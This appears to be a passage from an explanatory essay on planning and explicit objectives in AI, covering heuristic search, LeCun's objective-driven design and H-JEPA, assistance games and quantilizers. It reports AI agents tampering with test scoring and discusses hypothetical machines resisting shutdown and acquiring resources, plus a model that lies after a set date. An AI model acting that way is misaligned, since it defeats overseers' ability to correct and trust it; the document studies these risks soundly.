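W is the number of passengers waiting, each of whom must board and leave. R is the number already in the lift, who only have to leave. F is the number of different floors the lift still has to visit, not counting its current floor. Suppose the lift is on floor 1, and passengers on floors 2 and 3 both want to go to floor 5. The heuristic value is 2 × 2 + 0 + 3 = 7, and the shortest plan has seven actions: three lift movements, two boardings and two exits.

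With these heuristics, A* found shortest plans for 281 of 900 competition tasks, compared with 221 for Scorpion, a leading general-purpose planner. On 270 tasks from three domains that hadn't been public before, it solved 67 and Scorpion solved 51. LeanPlan had the advantage of a heuristic designed for each domain, and most tasks were still too hard for both planners. But once the model had written a heuristic, the planner could use it on any number of new tasks in that domain without calling the model again, and every plan it returned was provably the shortest. LeanPlan's proofs don't cover cases where it reports that a task has no plan.

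### Olympiad proofs in ordinary language

Mathematics allows a direct comparison between formal search and learned reasoning, because a proof can be written in a formal language such as Lean or in ordinary language. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof and its companion geometry system used formal search and scored 28 points out of 42. A year later, an advanced version of Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think read the problems and wrote its proofs in English. It solved five of the six problems within the contestants' time limit and scored 35 points, enough for a gold medal. OpenAI announced the same score for an experimental model, whose proofs were graded by former medallists rather than the official markers.

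The two years had different problems and different models, so the scores don't isolate the effect of dropping formal search. Formal methods also improved. Harmonic reported that its system Aristotle, which searches for proofs in Lean, had solved five of the 2025 problems too. The natural-language systems were much easier to use because nobody had to translate anything into a formal language, but people had to read their proofs to check them.

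The 2025 systems also used multiple lines of reasoning. Google says Deep Think explores several possible solutions in parallel and combines them before answering. This is a form of search, even though it builds no explicit tree of moves. A simpler version, a majority vote over 16 of R1-Zero's answers, raised its AIME score from 77.9% to 86.7%, on top of the gains from training.

It is therefore hard to say how many developers have done without a search program, because an outsider may not be able to tell whether an answer came from one long chain of thought or was chosen as the best of a hundred attempts. Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati suspected that o1 tried out possible continuations of its reasoning before choosing one, but couldn't check because OpenAI hid both the reasoning and the system's design.

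## Would an explicit utility function make a language-model system safer?

If a system has an explicit utility function, its developer can look up what the system counts as a good outcome and change it. By contrast, Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati couldn't find out how o1 chose its answers. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, thinks systems built around stated objectives would be safer than language models. But several founders of AI safety research worried that a powerful system of this kind would pursue a slightly wrong objective to an extreme.

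### An objective that stands apart

Suppose the delivery firm's planner sends a van down a street where children play. The firm can see that the utility function has no term for pedestrians and add one. If the planner were a language model, the firm would have to retrain it or reword its instructions, then test whether the change had worked. Asking the model about its priorities wouldn't be enough, as Yamin and colleagues' medical tests showed.

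LeCun's design tries to keep this advantage in a system that learns. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* describes six modules, including a world model, a cost module and an actor that proposes actions. LeCun explained how they work together in a Harvard lecture, *Objective-Driven AI* (LeCun, 2024):

1. The perception module estimates the current state.
2. The actor proposes a sequence of actions.
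3. The world model predicts the states that would follow.
4. The cost module scores those states, using a task cost and one or more guardrail costs.
5. The actor changes the actions to lower the total, and repeats this until it finds a good plan.

For predicted states s₁ to s_T, the total is

C_task(s_T) + Σ C_guard(s_t), summed over all steps t

LeCun's planner minimizes a total cost, which is equivalent to maximizing an explicit utility function, because a cost is a utility with the sign reversed. The task cost measures how far the final state is from the goal, while the guardrail costs apply to every state on the way. Suppose two routes reach the goal, and each minute of travel adds 1 to the total. A shortcut that takes 8 minutes but passes children, at a guardrail cost of 100, has a total of 108. A main road that takes 12 minutes and passes nobody has a total of 12, so the planner takes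 the main road. LeCun calls the guardrail terms "immutable", meaning that the system can't alter them.

He gives several reasons why language models can't offer this. One argument in the lecture is that if each token has a probability e of taking an answer outside the set of correct ones, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ, which is about 0.7% for e = 1% and n = 500. This assumes that errors are independent and that the model never corrects them. The argument has become much less convincing since R1-Zero learned to notice mistakes and start over, and later models began writing long, correct olympiad proofs.

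LeCun has a better argument about fine-tuning. In a Paris talk transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he contrasts systems that are safe by design with language models, which developers make safe by fine-tuning. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), an interview, he points out that developers can fine-tune a model for common questions but can't cover the endless unusual ones. A planner scores its options each time it acts, so its guardrails also apply in situations nobody trained it for.

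That is an advantage of direct over amortised optimisation, but only if the world model predicts well in those situations. The world model is also learned, and some situations will be unusual for it too. If its training data never included a child running out from between parked cars, it may predict an empty street, and the guardrail cost will then be zero.

### What AMI Labs has published

LeCun told Meta in November 2025 that he was leaving, and founded Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI). *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports his view that language models are useful but won't lead to real intelligence. Investors put $1.03 billion into the company at a valuation of $3.5 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026). On its website, AMI Labs promises systems that plan "subject to safety guardrails".

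AMI's clearest test of the planning part so far is *H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, October 2026). All five authors identify themselves as AMI researchers, whereas most earlier papers by AMI's staff had ties to their previous employers (French Tech Journal, *AMI + JEPA*, 2026). *H-JEPA* builds on LeCun's joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). A JEPA turns an image into a list of numbers, called a latent state, and learns to predict the next latent state instead of the next image. A JEPA can therefore leave out details that nobody could predict.

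H-JEPA stacks several of these world models, each predicting further ahead than the one below. The top level plans towards the goal, and its first predicted state becomes a subgoal for the next level down. This repeats until the lowest level chooses the robot's movements. In one test, a simulated four-legged robot had to cross a maze. It succeeded in 18% of attempts with one level, 73% with three and 63% with four. Planning with three levels also took less computation than planning with one. Three levels performed poorly in a task that involved pushing a T-shaped block, probably because the training recordings were too short.

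The top-level planner chooses the actions that minimise

‖ẑ − g‖²

where ẑ is the predicted final latent state and g is the latent state of the goal. The lower levels minimise the distance to their subgoals in the same way. None of these formulas has a guardrail term.

*RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2026) also plans by minimising the distance to a goal. French Tech Journal counts it among AMI's projects, but Zholus and colleagues credit the work to Meta and academic laboratories. They trained world models with up to 8 billion parameters on data from 12 kinds of robot, and larger models succeeded more often at grasping and moving objects with a real robot arm. *RoboJEPA*'s planning formula has no guardrail term either. The two papers support LeCun's claims about planning but don't yet test his claims about safety.

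### Extreme outcomes and useful means

The usual objection to explicit objectives is that they leave out things that matter. Stuart Russell, the textbook's co-author, has pointed out that when an objective mentions only some of the things that matter, an optimiser will often push the others to extreme values. The delivery planner, for example, would endanger children to save half a litre of fuel, because its objective includes fuel but not their safety. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in "Value is Fragile" (2009) that leaving out a single value could ruin the result. A machine that maximised good experiences but had no term for boredom might repeat the single best experience for ever.

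Reward models already show a mild version of this when too much optimisation produces bad answers that score well. According to the classic arguments, a capable planner would also protect its ability to keep optimising. In "The Basic AI Drives" (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro imagined a robot built only to win at chess. It can't win if it is switched off, and it could calculate better with more computers, so without special precautions it would resist being switched off and try to acquire other machines. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later used the term *instrumental convergence* for the idea that the same means, including survival, money and keeping one's goals unchanged, are useful for very different final goals.

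Simple arithmetic supports the idea. Suppose a machine can accept being switched off, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among nine others. If we assign utilities to the ten outcomes at random, there is a 90% chance that the best one requires staying on. Alex Turner and colleagues proved more general results of this kind in "Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" (2021). However, developers don't choose utilities at random, and the theorems concern optimal policies, which training rarely finds.

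Putting a limit on the utility function may not help either. Bostrom discusses a machine that gets a utility of 1 for making at least a million paperclips and 0 otherwise. Suppose that after finishing, it estimates a 99.999% probability that it has made enough. Building another factory to make spares and check the count might raise that to 99.9999%. If the utility function includes no penalty for building factories, a maximiser will build one even for this tiny gain. A penalty would prevent this, provided that it covered everything the machine might use up.

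### Is it safer to have no maximiser?

Some people think it is an advantage that language models don't explicitly maximise a utility function. A pretrained model imitates human writing, so most of what it proposes resembles something a person might do. It has also learned a great deal about what people mean. If asked to save fuel on a delivery round, it is unlikely to suggest driving through a playground, even without a rule against it.

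Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenic Kirk-Giannini made a fuller case in "Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe" (2023). They discuss agents that store their goals and plans as ordinary sentences and use a language model to act on them. A developer can give such an agent a goal in English without inventing a reward function, and can read its plans. On this view, a language model offers some of the readability that LeCun wants, without a formula to maximise.

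The reply is that the main arguments about risk need only goal-directed behaviour. Joe Carlsmith's report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), for example, concerns systems that make plans in pursuit of objectives and understand how power would help them, whether or not they have a utility function. The General Problem Solver had no utility function, but if its task was to get a van with an empty tank across town, it would make filling the tank a goal. People also seek money and influence, although their preferences are often inconsistent. The dispute over whether capable agents must have coherent preferences therefore matters less to these arguments than it might seem.

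Language-model agents have no explicit utility function, yet some have tampered with the scoring of their tests instead of doing the task.

A planner that stops at the first working plan is still somewhat safer than a maximiser, because it has no reason to build a second paperclip factory. But a system that pursues a goal persistently enough can do harm along the way, and reinforcement learning on long tasks rewards persistence. Developers who want a system to act have therefore looked for ways to keep an explicit objective without maximising it blindly.

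### Assistance games

In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell proposes building machines that aim to satisfy people's preferences, start out uncertain what those preferences are, and learn about them from what people do. The mathematical form of this proposal is an *assistance game*. *AssistanceZero* (2025) defines this as a game in which a human and an assistant act in the same environment and share a reward function that only the human knows.

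Suppose an assistant with access to the sister's email has drafted the letter to her brother. It estimates a 70% chance that she would want this draft sent. Sending it has a utility of 10 if she would and −20 if she wouldn't. Interrupting her to ask reduces utility by 1, and we assume for now that she always answers correctly.

| Choice | If she wants it sent (70%) | If she doesn't (30%) | Expected utility |
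| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Send it now | 10 | −20 | 1 |
| Discard it | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ask first | 9 | −1 | 6 |

Asking has the highest expected utility, so the assistant asks without needing a rule that requires it. Similarly, a machine can have a reason to let someone switch it off, because a person who tries to do so probably knows something about the objective that the machine doesn't. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues analysed this case in "The Off-Switch Game" (2016).

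The assistant no longer has a reason to ask once it is confident enough. In the example, it should send the letter without asking if it is more than 95% sure that she would approve. That is sensible if its confidence is justified, but an assistant that starts with the wrong assumptions can become confident and still be wrong. Yudkowsky calls a version of this the problem of fully updated deference. Once a machine has learned all it expects to learn from people, its uncertainty no longer gives it a reason to defer to them.

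The sister can also make mistakes. If she gives the wrong answer with probability ε, asking her has an expected utility of 6 − 13ε. When ε is above about 38%, asking is worse than sending the letter at once. The assistant therefore needs an accurate model of how people choose and err, and Armstrong and Mindermann's result means it can't get one from behaviour alone.

Assistance games are also hard to solve. According to *AssistanceZero*, earlier experiments used small grid worlds, at most about ten possible reward settings, and artificial goals such as collecting lemons. Its own game takes place in Minecraft, where the assistant has to work out from a player's actions which structure the player wants to build. There are about 10^400 possible goals, so no program could list them.

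The method extends AlphaZero. A neural network predicts what the player will do next and what rewards will follow, and MCTS uses these predictions to plan the assistant's moves. The resulting assistant did better than ones trained by imitation or by reinforcement learning without this planning. In a study with human players, it reduced the number of actions they needed to finish a building.

This is good evidence that explicit planning can work with an objective the program doesn't know. But a building in Minecraft has a definite finished state, whereas the sister may not know what she wants to tell her brother until she has read a few drafts.

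*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) describes earlier methods as successful in experiments but without proof that they learn to play optimally. The two players in an assistance game can settle into an *equilibrium*, a pair of strategies that neither player can improve on by changing strategy alone, even though a different pair would be better for both. Finding the best equilibrium is computationally intractable in general. The paper proposes learning methods for a narrower class, called communication games.

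### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor proposed a different restraint in "Quantilizers" (2016). A quantilizer has an ordinary utility function and a *base distribution*, which is a set of ordinary actions with a probability for each, such as what people usually do in that situation. It ranks these actions by expected utility, keeps the best fraction q of the probability, and samples from that fraction at random instead of always taking the highest-scoring action.

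A language model can supply the base distribution. With q = 25%, a program could sample 100 letters, rank them by a reward model's score, and pick one of the top 25 at random. The earlier example, in which a flawed score ranked a rare page of apologies above a kind, clear refusal, shows why this might help. With a large sample, the results are:

| Fraction kept, q | Chance of a page of apologies | Average true quality |
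| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% (no selection) | 2% | 0.74 |
| 50% | 4% | 0.88 |
| 25% | 8% | 0.86 |
| 10% | 20% | 0.80 |
| 2% | 100% | 0.40 |

Keeping a fraction q multiplies the probability of any action by at most 1/q. So for any kind of harm with a cost c that is never negative, even one that nobody has thought of,

expected cost of the quantilizer ≤ (expected cost of the base distribution) / q

If one ordinary action in a million is disastrous, a quantilizer with q = 1% has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of picking a disastrous one each time it chooses. A maximiser has no such limit, because it always picks the highest-scoring action, even if that action is disastrous.

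Best-of-n has the same kind of limit, since it makes any answer at most n times as likely. But the best of four samples averages the 80th percentile of the score, while a quantilizer with q = 25% averages the 87.5th. Taylor showed that no method achieves a higher expected utility than a quantilizer under the same limit.

The guarantee depends on how safe the base distribution is. A pretrained model has learned from liars as well as honest people, and reinforcement learning may have moved a newer model far from ordinary human behaviour. The limit also weakens over a series of choices. With q = 10% at each of six steps, a particular sequence can become up to a million times as likely. Staying close to ordinary actions also makes a quantilizer less able to solve hard problems. If fewer than one in a thousand attempts drawn from the base distribution would solve a problem, a quantilizer with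 q = 10% will solve it less than 1% of the time.

### How readable is a readable formula?

In LeCun's argument and both of these proposals, the objective is a separate part of the program. But a person can read a formula without knowing what its terms measure. "Subtract 1 for each litre of fuel" is clear because a gauge measures fuel. "Subtract 100 if the van endangers a child" is just as short, but it needs a program that recognises children and danger, and that program will probably be a neural network.

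The formula in *H-JEPA* is a good example because it is only the distance between two lists of numbers. To find out what those numbers represented, Zhang, Terver and colleagues trained probes to recover facts about the scene and decoders to turn the numbers back into pictures. In the maze, the higher levels kept the robot's position but lost much of the detail about its legs. In another task, they kept the position of the agent the planner controlled but increasingly lost the position of a distractor, a second object that moved on its own and occasionally jumped elsewhere.

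The higher levels dropped these details because they changed quickly and were hard to predict far ahead. Dropping them is useful for reaching a distant goal, but a guardrail about the distractor would fail at any level that no longer represented its position, even though the formula still looked correct. LeCun's design puts guardrails at every level, and the lowest level keeps the fast-changing details, so its guardrail might catch what the higher ones miss. Someone would still have to check that each level represents whatever its guardrail is supposed to protect.

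The same difficulty affects the fixed part of LeCun's cost module, which he calls the intrinsic cost. *LeCun’s “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* argues that the design might lead to controllable AI, but only if someone solves a hard problem with the intrinsic cost. A programmer who wants to specify in advance a cost for harming people has to connect it to a learned world model without knowing how that model will represent people or harm.

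Tests of behaviour can't fully settle what a learned concept means. An opinion article in Scientific American compares "tell humans the truth" with a rule to tell the truth until a certain date and then lie. Both fit all the evidence from before that date. The article concludes that no research could tell them apart in time. That goes too far, because researchers can also examine a network's internal activity, and simpler explanations are usually more plausible. But the problem applies just as much to an explicit utility function if a network supplies its "honesty" score. The programmer can read and adjust the weight on honesty and still be wrong about what the network scores as honest.

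Goals in plain English have the same weakness, because the language model determines in practice what "don't hurt his feelings" means. An explicit limit is easiest to trust when someone can measure its input without the network. The sister could forbid her assistant from sending money, and her bank could enforce that rule without any model of her brother's feelings.
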